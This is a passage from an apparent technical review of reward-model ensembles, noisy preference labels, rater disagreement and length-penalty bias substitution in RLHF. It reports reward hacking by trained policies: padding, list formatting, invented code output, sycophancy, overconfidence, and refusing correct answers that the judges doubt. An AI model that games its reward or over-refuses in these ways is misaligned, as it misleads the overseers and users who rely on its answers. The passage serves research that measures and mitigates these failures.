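Most of the methods described so far need advance information, such as a flip rate, some clean labels or a list of features to remove. Training several reward models does not require this information. If a policy finds an answer that one model overrates because of a quirk in its training, the other models probably lack that quirk and will score the answer lower. Their disagreement is a sign that the high score may be an error, and it could reveal even errors that nobody thought to look for. CRM used the same idea to screen training labels, while an ensemble of reward models applies it to every new answer the policy writes.

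The weakness of this approach is that reward models with the same error won't disagree about it.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning several scores into one:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which is the lowest score that any model gives
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean and λ sets the size of the penalty.

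Suppose three reward models each score the same three answers to one prompt. Two are the concise and padded answers from the earlier length-bias example. The third answer is off topic, but the first model happens to score it very highly.

| Answer | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
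| Off topic | 0 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | −0.29 |
| Padded | 0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.50 |

The first model alone would rank the off-topic answer first. Taking the mean lowers that answer's score from 4.0 to 1.4, still higher than the concise answer's. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank the off-topic answer last. But all three rules rank the padded answer first, because every model has learned the length bias and their scores for that answer barely differ.

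The minimum and the variance penalty also require the models to share a zero point, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small training penalty on the square of r(chosen) + r(rejected), which pushes the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

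combined score = −β · log(average of exp(−r/β)).

The formula comes from imagining an adversary who chooses how much weight each reward model gets. The adversary tries to lower the weighted average score, but incurs a penalty of β times the KL divergence from equal weights. If β is very large, the weights stay nearly equal and the result is close to the mean. If β is close to zero, the adversary puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. For normally distributed scores, the formula subtracts the variance divided by 2β from the mean.

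With β = 1, the adversary gives the first model a weight of 1% on the off-topic answer, and the combined score is 0.49. The matching variance penalty, with λ = 0.5, gives −0.29, lower than all three scores. The penalty overshoots because three scores with one extreme value don't resemble a normal distribution. The variance is also hard to estimate. With five models, the typical error is about 71% of the true value.

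Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version of the formula in which uncertainty *raises* an answer's score. The argument for lowering uncertain scores instead is that training pushes a policy toward high scores, so the policy tends to produce answers that some model overrates.

### Random flips and a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. It labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They then trained five reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, on the same labels. The five differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training pairs. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

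The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt, a KL of about 8.4. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to overoptimization, with or without flipped labels. The plain mean avoided it when the labels were correct, but its gold score eventually fell when 25% of them were flipped. Compared with the average result for a single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with flipped ones. These percentages depend on where the gold score's zero point is set, so they are hard to compare with those from other studies.

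Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 steps of PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated the rest, with no noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which also held back real improvement.

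The variance between the five models' scores helps explain why the mean did worse. With flipped labels, this variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had moved towards answers that some models scored much higher than others did.

Ensembles of four and five models performed similarly, and noticeably better than ensembles of three. The two conservative rules still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the policy.

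### Human labels and different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels for two tasks, chat and summaries of Reddit posts. In a third task, the reward measured whether a news summary was consistent with its article. They pretrained the language model T5 five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times. This gave 25 reward models for each task at each model size, up to 3 billion parameters.

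The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining were more likely to overrate the same answers.

The researchers then compared ensembles of five reward models that differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. They selected Reddit summaries by the ensemble's mean score and judged the results with a larger T5 reward model. Against summaries from the starting policy, those chosen by the ensemble with different pretraining won 90% of comparisons, those chosen by the ensemble with shared pretraining won 87.3%, and those chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% on average. The rule for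 combining scores mattered less, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum generally did worse than the alternatives.

Reinforcement learning sometimes lowered the score given by the larger T5 model while the training reward was still rising. This happened most with single reward models and often with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining. When the members had different pretraining, it happened only with the smallest reward models. However, the larger T5 model had learned from the same preference data as the reward models. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which had not learned from that data, showed more reward hacking.

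Eisenstein and colleagues also examined how answers changed under the ensembles with different pretraining. In the human chat data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly 50% of answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence of text they shared with the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vaguer summary has fewer details to get wrong.

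The ensemble didn't prevent any of these changes because all its members gave such answers high scores. The raters had slightly preferred longer summaries but had shown no detectable preference for lists. Reward models can therefore share an error that isn't visible in the labels.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but underestimate it far from that data. For example, suppose the training answers have 50 to 150 words and the longer ones are slightly better. Five reward models may all extend this trend to 500 words and give very similar scores to an answer unlike any that a rater has judged. Randomly flipped labels might make this worse. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when the researchers flipped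 half of them.

### Why the two studies reached different verdicts

Both studies found that ensembles usually do better than a single reward model. They disagree about whether ensembles can stop overoptimization, and differences in their designs explain much of the disagreement.

In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the same gold model supplied the labels and judged the results, so the labels contained random flips but no bias relative to that judge. The reward models' errors came from the flips, limited data and small model size, and such errors are more likely to differ between training runs. The experiment couldn't detect errors that the reward models learned from the gold model itself. Eisenstein and colleagues could detect shared errors because they measured list use and response length directly.

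They also trained each policy roughly to convergence, while Coste and colleagues ran PPO for a fixed 3,000 steps in most experiments. A policy trained for longer has more chances to find an error that all the reward models share.

Model size may explain why the studies favored different rules. Most of Coste and colleagues' results come from reward models with 44 million parameters, while Eisenstein and colleagues' smallest had 220 million. On Reddit summaries, the conservative rules did slightly better than the mean for the smaller T5 models. This suggests that penalizing disagreement helps most when individual reward models are unreliable.

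### What averaging can't remove

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a theorem that covers both results. Let r̄ be the average score that an answer would get over all possible training runs of a reward model. If a policy is optimized against the mean of n independently trained reward models, its true reward approaches that of a policy optimized against r̄ as n grows, and the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

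If the errors average to zero for every answer, r̄ is the true reward and the ensemble approaches the best possible policy. If the models share a bias, r̄ contains it, and adding more models brings the policy closer to the best one for that biased reward. The theorem builds on the covariance formula and, like the earlier limit on the damage from a wrong score, guarantees little for small ensembles when β is small.

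The two-answer example shows how an ensemble can make a bias worse. The concise answer's margin was 0.57 with 20% random flips and −0.5 with the length bias. Suppose each reward model learns the margin in its labels plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the probability that the ensemble's mean score ranks the concise answer first.

| Models in the ensemble | Labels with random flips | Labels with a length bias |
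|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 31% |
| 5 | 90% | 13% |
| 25 | 99.8% | 0.6% |

A single model trained on the biased labels sometimes gets the order right by luck, but an ensemble of 25 almost never does.

In practice, reward models share some of their errors and not others. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for this case. If each of k models has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

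variance of the mean's error = σ² · [1/k + ρ · (k − 1)/k].

An ensemble of k models with average correlation ρ is therefore equivalent to k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent models. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8.

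We can't detect the shared part of the error from the scores alone. If three models all score an answer at 1.5, its true reward may be 1.5 with no error, or 0 with an error of 1.5 in every model. Ferrara and colleagues' proof about rater bias has the same structure.

Disagreement among reward models measures the part of their error that tends to cancel when their scores are averaged, so penalizing it may not add much. Afrin and Shihab compared several selection rules on maths problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, five reward models scored them, and each rule selected one. The mean selected a correct answer on 10% of the 120 test problems, the minimum and the variance penalty each on 10.8%, and the best single model on 7.5%. None of the differences from the mean was statistically reliable.

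Only about 37% of the problems had a correct answer to select, so the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage. Coste and colleagues also found that the mean overoptimized when they selected the best of 12,500 answers, which is much stronger selection than choosing among 32.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

Scoring an answer with an ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much memory and computation as using one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the models' weights to produce one model of the original size. This works only if all the models start from the same pretrained network, so that their weights stay close enough during fine-tuning for the average to be a good model too.

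The researchers trained small versions of Google's PaLM model to score Reddit summaries, using labels from a larger PaLM model. In one experiment they reversed 25% of the training labels. The weight-averaged model matched the reversed labels less often than an ensemble that averaged scores, and it was more accurate on summaries from other policies. Averaging scores did little to prevent memorization of the reversed labels, which may help explain why optimizing against the plain mean led to overoptimization in Coste and colleagues' experiment.

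Ramé and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified two-layer network. Suppose each training run learns a feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature a weight of p. Averaging the network's weights gives p², because it shrinks the feature in both the layer that detects it and the layer that uses it. A useful feature that 90% of runs learn keeps a weight of 0.81, while a spurious one that 20% of runs learn from flipped labels falls to 0.04. If every run learns a length bias, p is 1 and the bias keeps its full weight. The researchers acknowledge that their method would probably reproduce such a bias.

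In reinforcement learning, a policy trained with a reward model made by averaging the weights of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with the best single one. The PaLM labeller that supplied the preference labels also judged the comparisons, so this test couldn't detect the labeller's biases. Weight averaging delayed overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Using ten models instead of six delayed it further without raising peak performance.

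Weight averaging leaves only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalize. It also rules out the differences in pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful. To save compute, Ramé and colleagues compared it only with ordinary ensembles of two models, rather than the four or five that Coste and colleagues recommend.

### Cheaper ways to estimate uncertainty

*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other ways to make an ensemble more efficient. One design uses a single shared network with several output layers. Another gives each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. In a comparison that *UMM-RM* cites, the LoRA version was more effective against reward hacking. In both designs the members share a pretrained network, so they are likely to share its errors.

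Other methods need only one reward model. Hahami and colleagues recommend a Bayesian output layer, which gives a mean and a variance for each answer in a single pass. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of a prediction range so that it contains the right value for a chosen share of held-out examples. The method then adjusts each reward's effect on policy training according to its uncertainty. On HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, it reduced reward hacking compared with standard GRPO. However, conformal prediction's usual guarantee applies to answers that resemble the held-out examples, and training moves the policy's answers away from those examples.

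*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines disagreement within an ensemble with disagreement between raters, and reduces the influence of rewards where either is high. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simulated control and decision tasks, but the method was not tested on language models.

### Where the method stands

Researchers now also use ensembles in other work. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trains three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models on different random resamples of the data, and uses them both to provide the reward and to measure uncertainty. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) applies the idea to policies that learn from their own answers without human labels. It pools the answers of several policies to decide what to reward, so that one policy's confident mistake has less influence.

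Developers could also combine models from different companies for diversity, but this may help less than they hope. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes. It also describes a shared error that remains even when a jury of several models does the judging. If the judges doubt a certain kind of correct answer, the policy learns to refuse to give such answers even when it knows them.

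It is also uncertain how much ensembles help the largest models. Eisenstein and colleagues built their ensembles from reward models with at most 3 billion parameters, and Afrin and Shihab say that their own findings may not extend to frontier-size policies.

Developers need evidence about quality from outside the ensemble to measure an error that all its members share. One outside judge isn't enough, because its own errors look exactly like a shared error when developers compare the members with it. Afrin and Shihab prove that two outside measures can be enough if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors. For maths, the two measures might be an exact answer check and a separate reward model.

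Suitable measures are harder to find for open-ended prompts. Afrin and Shihab tried two separate reward models, which had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. Even on maths, 80 pairs of answers were too few to give a useful limit on the harm from selection, and Afrin and Shihab estimate that a precise enough measurement would take about 100,000.

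## In dispute: how much harm random noise does, and whether disagreement is error

A developer with a limited budget has to decide how much of it to spend on countering randomly flipped labels. Some researchers think that flips mostly waste data. If so, collecting more labels will make up for them, and the remaining effort should go into removing biases. Others see random noise as a main cause of reward hacking. If they are right, using noise-corrected losses and finding bad labels should come first.

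### Performance at different noise rates

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran an experiment that later papers often cite. Their policy was T5-Large, an older language model with 770 million parameters, and the two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers paired at random. A gold reward model with 11 billion parameters labelled the pairs. The researchers then corrupted the labels in one of three ways:

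- random flips, equally likely on every pair
- Bradley-Terry choices, with a temperature that controls how often the worse answer wins
- choices by an imperfect reward model, which they simulated by adding normally distributed errors to the gold scores.

They trained the policy with DPO and measured its win rate, which is how often the gold model preferred its answers to the starting policy's. Below 30% noise, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy still won more than half the time at 45% noise. Training made it worse only at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

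For random flips, the factor 1 − 2e explains this shape. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% reduces the better answer's lead from 80% to 60% of its original size, while raising it from 40% to 50% reduces the lead from 20% to zero. The number of labels needed rises 1.8-fold between flip rates of 10% and 20%, and fourfold between 40% and 45%.

Later papers often mention only the steep part of the curve. Xu and colleagues, for example, write that 10% more flips can lower performance by 30%, but not that this happens only at noise rates above 40%. The original paper's abstract also leads with that figure. Yet nearly all the noise rates that Gao, Alon and Metzler collected from earlier studies were between 15% and 37%. Most datasets are therefore not on the steep part of the curve, though one at the top of that range is close to it.

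The three kinds of noise did similar harm, and the researchers concluded that the noise rate matters more than the type. But under all three, each pair is still more likely than not to be labeled correctly. The comparison therefore leaves out errors that reverse the majority label, as a shared length bias can, and the two-answer example suggests those errors are the worst.

The type of noise did affect whether filtering helped. Keeping only the pairs that were clear according to the gold model helped against the second and third kinds, whose errors fall mostly on close pairs, even though it removed over half of the data. It did not help against random flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. This was a best case for filtering, because developers don't have a gold model to filter with. A stronger KL penalty and more dropout (switching off random parts of the network during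 training) didn't help against any of the three kinds of noise.

### Evidence that random errors mostly slow learning

Im and Li prove that training can tolerate flip rates near one half, which supports the view that random noise does less harm. Their guarantee requires the flip rate to stay some distance from one half, and that distance shrinks roughly as √(log N / N), where N is the number of pairs.

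More evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program or a model checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when the checker is wrong. Suppose the checker accepts wrong answers with probability *a* and rejects right ones with probability *b*. The average reward is then 1 − *b* for a right answer and *a* for a wrong one. Training compares answers to the same question, so it depends on the gap between these averages, 1 − *a* − *b*. If both error rates equal *e*, the gap is again 1 − 2*e*.

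Policies can learn even when noise leaves only a small gap between the average rewards for correct and incorrect answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of maths problems although the researchers had flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training still worked well when 60% of the answer keys were randomly wrong. At 90%, about 120 of some 1,200 keys were still correct, but the policy did worse than one trained on a single correct example.

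Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors by training two small models on decimal arithmetic with a checker whose errors they controlled. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. For systematic errors, they made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word. Accuracy stopped rising at 64% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 86% under a correct checker. The policy trained with "Certainly" kept most of its reasoning intact, but the one trained with "python" learned to write Python-like code and invent its output.

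The error rate at the start didn't predict these outcomes. In another test, the checker accepted answers close to the right one. When it accepted only those that were off in one direction, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the policy ended up worse.

Tolerance of random errors also has limits. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi report losses of between 0.2 and 30.7 points from random flips in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), an experiment with a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Even entirely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same maths problems by 21 points, but they did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse. The Qwen model may already have been trained on many of the test problems,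 so some of the apparent tolerance may come from that earlier training.

The difference between model families appears again in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), where each corrupted answer key was the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the keys were corrupted. Llama models earned high rewards in training but generalized poorly.

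### Evidence that wrong labels are destructive

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier studies underestimated the damage because some of the labels they treated as wrong were correct. Zhu and Kang checked 20 answer keys from a dataset that was supposed to contain only incorrect ones, and 8 were correct. A fuller check removed 16% of the data. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on what remained gave 9% lower accuracy than training on clean data, and was no better than rewarding the policy for putting its answer in a box. A correction for noisy rewards didn't help in a test with 50% wrong keys, even though they gave it the true noise rate.

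They also corrected 372 of 600 human-written answers in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Models trained on the original answers were 6 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. These are real human errors, but a 62% error rate is far above most estimates for preference data.

The wrong maths keys came from the model's own mistakes, so they were not random flips. If a key is an arbitrary number, the policy almost never matches it, so almost every answer gets a reward of 0 and the policy learns almost nothing from the question. If the key is the policy's most common mistake, training reinforces that mistake. The average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with clean ones. Gupta and Joshi use this distinction to resolve much of the conflict. They argue that policies tolerate random errors fairly well, but that errors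 matching the model's own tendencies do lasting damage.

### How a random flip becomes a lasting error

These results carry over only partly to preference labels. A checker that errs at random on each answer may reject an answer once and accept it the next time, so the policy has nothing to exploit. A flipped preference label introduces an error into the reward model during training, and that error is the same every time the policy produces that answer. A random labeling mistake therefore becomes a systematic error for the policy.

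*Aligning to Illusions* measures the effect of such flips on two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), using HH-RLHF. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9 points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average margin shrank much faster. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved DeBERTa's margin, and flipping 33% halved Gemma's.

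DeBERTa's scores also followed length more closely as the flip rate rose, which is the most direct evidence that random noise contributes to reward hacking. Random flips can't put a preference for length into the labels, since they reverse choices of long and short answers alike. More likely, they weaken what the reward model learns from the labels, so a preference for length from another source, such as pretraining, makes up more of the score.

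Flipping labels didn't make the selected answers worse, however. When reward models trained on flipped labels chose the best of up to 64 answers, the gain in gold score shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%. The reward models' own scores still rose with the number of answers. At a 50% flip rate, this is reward hacking but not overoptimization, because the gold score didn't fall. But best-of-64 is mild optimization. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, which used much stronger selection, selecting by an ensemble's mean score led to overoptimization only when labels were flipped.

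Flipped labels can turn a safe reward into an exploitable one if data is limited and optimization is strong. But the evidence doesn't support calling uniform random flips a main cause of reward hacking in general. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the gold score fell even though no labels were flipped.

### What experiments with flipped labels can show

Most of these experiments flip every label with the same probability, which is the kind of error least able to reverse an ordering. *Aligning to Illusions* reports a harsher test, in which reversing all the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. In contrast, Bukharin and colleagues' simulated robots failed to learn when the labels on the clearest pairs were reversed. Which pairs matter most may depend on the task,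 but an average flip rate doesn't show which pairs were mislabeled.

The choice of measure is another weakness. Im and Li tested whether models could classify held-out statements and left reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps producing new answers, to future work. Accuracy on fixed pairs can be high while margins collapse, as happened with DeBERTa. Gao, Alon and Metzler did train policies, but a lower win rate shows only that a policy improved less. To detect overoptimization, they would have had to track both the reward score and the gold score during training.

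The same stated flip rate can also correspond to different total error rates, because datasets such as HH-RLHF already contain errors before anyone adds more. Gao, Alon and Metzler avoided this problem by starting with labels from a gold model.

A fairer test would borrow Egashira and colleagues' design. Researchers could corrupt the same share of preference labels either at random or only where the worse answer is longer, then optimize a policy hard against each resulting reward model and compare the gold scores.

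### When raters want different things

All these experiments count a label as wrong if it contradicts a gold model or an answer key. Human raters' labels have no such standard to be checked against, and two raters may disagree because they need different things from an answer.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is, which instructions they followed and whether they were tired. They prove that with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score, as in the earlier example with uneven flip rates.

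Suppose answer A is terse and technical, B is the same answer with the terms explained, and C is a long introduction for newcomers. Experts make up 60% of the raters and rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst. The other 40% are beginners, who rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | Experts (60%) | Beginners (40%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A wins 60% |
| A or C | A | C | A wins 60% |
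| B or C | B | B | B wins 100% |

B wins 70% of its comparisons on average, A wins 60% and C wins 20%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, then A, then C. Neither group ranks them in this order, and the majority prefers A to B. Nobody has made a mistake, and B may well be a sensible compromise.

But the experts could get the result they want by lying. If they claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to lie like this whenever developers pool their labels.

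Their main example concerns how strongly people care. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on ratings from its customers, most of whom come from wealthy families and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose including this information lowers each wealthy student's benefit by 1 point and raises each poor student's by 20. If 80% of the raters are wealthy, the information raises the average benefit by 3.2 points, but the answer that includes it wins only 20% of comparisons. A policy that initially gave this answer half the time would give it 0.4% of the time after optimal training with β = 0.25.

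Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of processing comparisons alone can always recover even the ranking of answers by average benefit, because a choice records which answer a rater prefers but not by how much.

### A distribution of rewards instead of one score

Their proposal is distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible rewards. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

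P(A chosen over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, it wins only 64%. An answer that some raters love and others hate will win a middling share of comparisons against strong and weak opponents alike, and training can pick up on this. Unlike the disagreement within an ensemble, this spread doesn't disappear with more data.

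Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, where some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The reward models had no information about which instructions applied to which pair. They then compared the models' scores for safe and harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. The DPL results below come from a second version, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward values.

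| Reward model | Harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, DPL, average reward | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, DPL, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the reward that an answer has only a 1% chance of falling below. It penalizes answers that are very good by one standard and very bad by the other. With the normal version, using the cautious score reduced the failures from 30.5% to 20.3% and lowered accuracy by 2 points.

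The researchers didn't train a policy against the cautious score, so we don't know how well it would hold up under optimization. The two sets of instructions also conflicted more sharply than most raters' tastes do. Careless raters and opposing values both widen the spread, so a wide spread alone isn't enough to tell which is the cause.

### What noise correction does to a minority

If 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% sincerely prefer the other, a developer who mistakes the dissent for a 20% flip rate will calculate that (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 100% of raters prefer the first answer. The corrected reward model then behaves as though nobody had disagreed. Even an assumed flip rate of 10% cuts the minority from 20% to 12.5%. In the Pell Grant example, the correction would remove the little weight the poorer students' choices still had.

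Methods that assess each label separately can do the same. A filter may discard the minority's labels because they look unusual. Xu and colleagues model a label as a true intention followed by corruption from outside, such as distraction or tampering. If their method wrongly classifies a sincere preference as probably flipped, it trains the policy on that pair toward the opposite of what the rater wanted.

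### Disagreement within a single rater

Researchers who worry about noise can reply that some disagreement has nothing to do with values. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person may give the same greeting very different scores on different occasions. They argue that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to represent diverse preferences.

In a related experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people chose between answers and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and 91% of the time they didn't object. In about a fifth of the trials, they justified the rejected answer by its own content, but in another third, their reasons fitted their original choice. They also couldn't see the two answers side by side. The result shows that people often lose track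 of their choices, but it doesn't establish that they had no preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues also describe raters who are consistent but understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Clearer instructions would resolve that disagreement, but a separate reward model for each rater would preserve it.

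To separate these cases, developers need more than one anonymous label per pair:

| Data | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The same item again in a later session | Raters without a stable preference |
| Equivalent items in different words | Judgments that depend on wording |
| Answers in random order | Careless choices based on position |
| Rater identifiers and several items per criterion | Raters who interpret the criterion differently |

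Suppose again that 20% of the labels on some kind of pair favor the minority answer. Two different raters will agree 68% of the time whether every rater chooses that answer at random 20% of the time, or a fifth of the raters always choose it and the rest never do. But a rater asked twice will give the same answer 68% of the time in the first case and every time in the second, so distinguishing the two cases requires repeated labels from identifiable raters.

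Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used preference datasets lack repeated items, and suggest that even a small repeated subset would help. But repetition can't separate a value from a bias, because a rater who always picks the longer answer is consistent whether they want more detail or just skim. Developers could test which it is by offering two answers with the same information at different lengths and seeing whether the preference remains.

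## In dispute: whether removing one bias moves the exploitation elsewhere

Suppose developers establish that part of the raters' preference for long answers is a bias, and remove that part from the reward. Training still pushes the policy to raise its score, which still contains other errors. Supporters of debiasing expect better answers because the policy has one fewer error to exploit. Critics expect the policy to exploit the remaining errors more, and perhaps to end up no better than before.

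Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make the critics' most detailed case in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They accept that removing a bias can work, but argue that the usual tests can't show whether it has. The methods they re-test include the linear probe from *One Bias After Another*, an earlier paper that Lamparth and Fein also worked on.

### Why correcting one bias affects other features

The argument starts from the fact that features such as length, confident tone and flattery are correlated with one another and carry some information about quality. For example, cautious answers tend to be longer because hedges take extra words, and complete answers tend to be longer too. A penalty on length therefore also discourages caution and completeness.

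Lamparth and colleagues measured one such correlation in 14,375 answers from eight language models. The prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and other users had judged every poster to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a penalty on length could favor sycophancy.

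A prompt with three possible answers shows how a length penalty can help or harm. The careful answer is correct, states its doubts and is 100 words long. The padded answer is 300 words long, and the blunt answer is a confident wrong guess of 50 words. The true reward is 1 for the careful answer and 0 for the other two. The reward model scores the careful answer 1, the padded one 1.5 and the blunt one 0.9, so it overrates both length and confidence. The starting policy produces the careful answer 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. The table shows the optimal policy at β = 0.25 under different length penalties.

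| Penalty per 100 words | Careful | Padded | Blunt | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 46% | 4% | 190 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1% | 18% | 94 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.02% | 38% | 81 |
| 2 | 18% | 0% | 82% | 59 |

The smallest penalty removes nearly all the padding and raises the average true reward, which equals the share of careful answers, from 0.50 to 0.80. But blunt answers also become four times as common. Because almost no padding remains, heavier penalties mainly replace careful answers with blunt ones. At a penalty of 2, answers are shorter still, but the policy is much worse than with no penalty.

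Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimization pressure that moves from one feature to another. Their own mathematics suggests a less dramatic account. In their simplest model, features are normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Removing a bonus of a points for each unit of length then changes the policy's average for another feature by

−ρ · a/β,

where ρ is the correlation between that feature and length in the starting policy's answers. The reward model's weight for the other feature doesn't appear in the formula. If short answers tend to be confident ones, the policy becomes more confident when it stops favoring length, even if the reward model ignores confidence.

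The weight matters more when a policy chooses among a few distinct answers. In the three-answer example with a penalty of 2, removing the 0.9-point bonus for confidence would cut the blunt answer's share from 82% to 11%, close to where it started.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether this happens in real training by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's score minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They trained four policies with different random seeds at each penalty level.

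| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Match between confidence and correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

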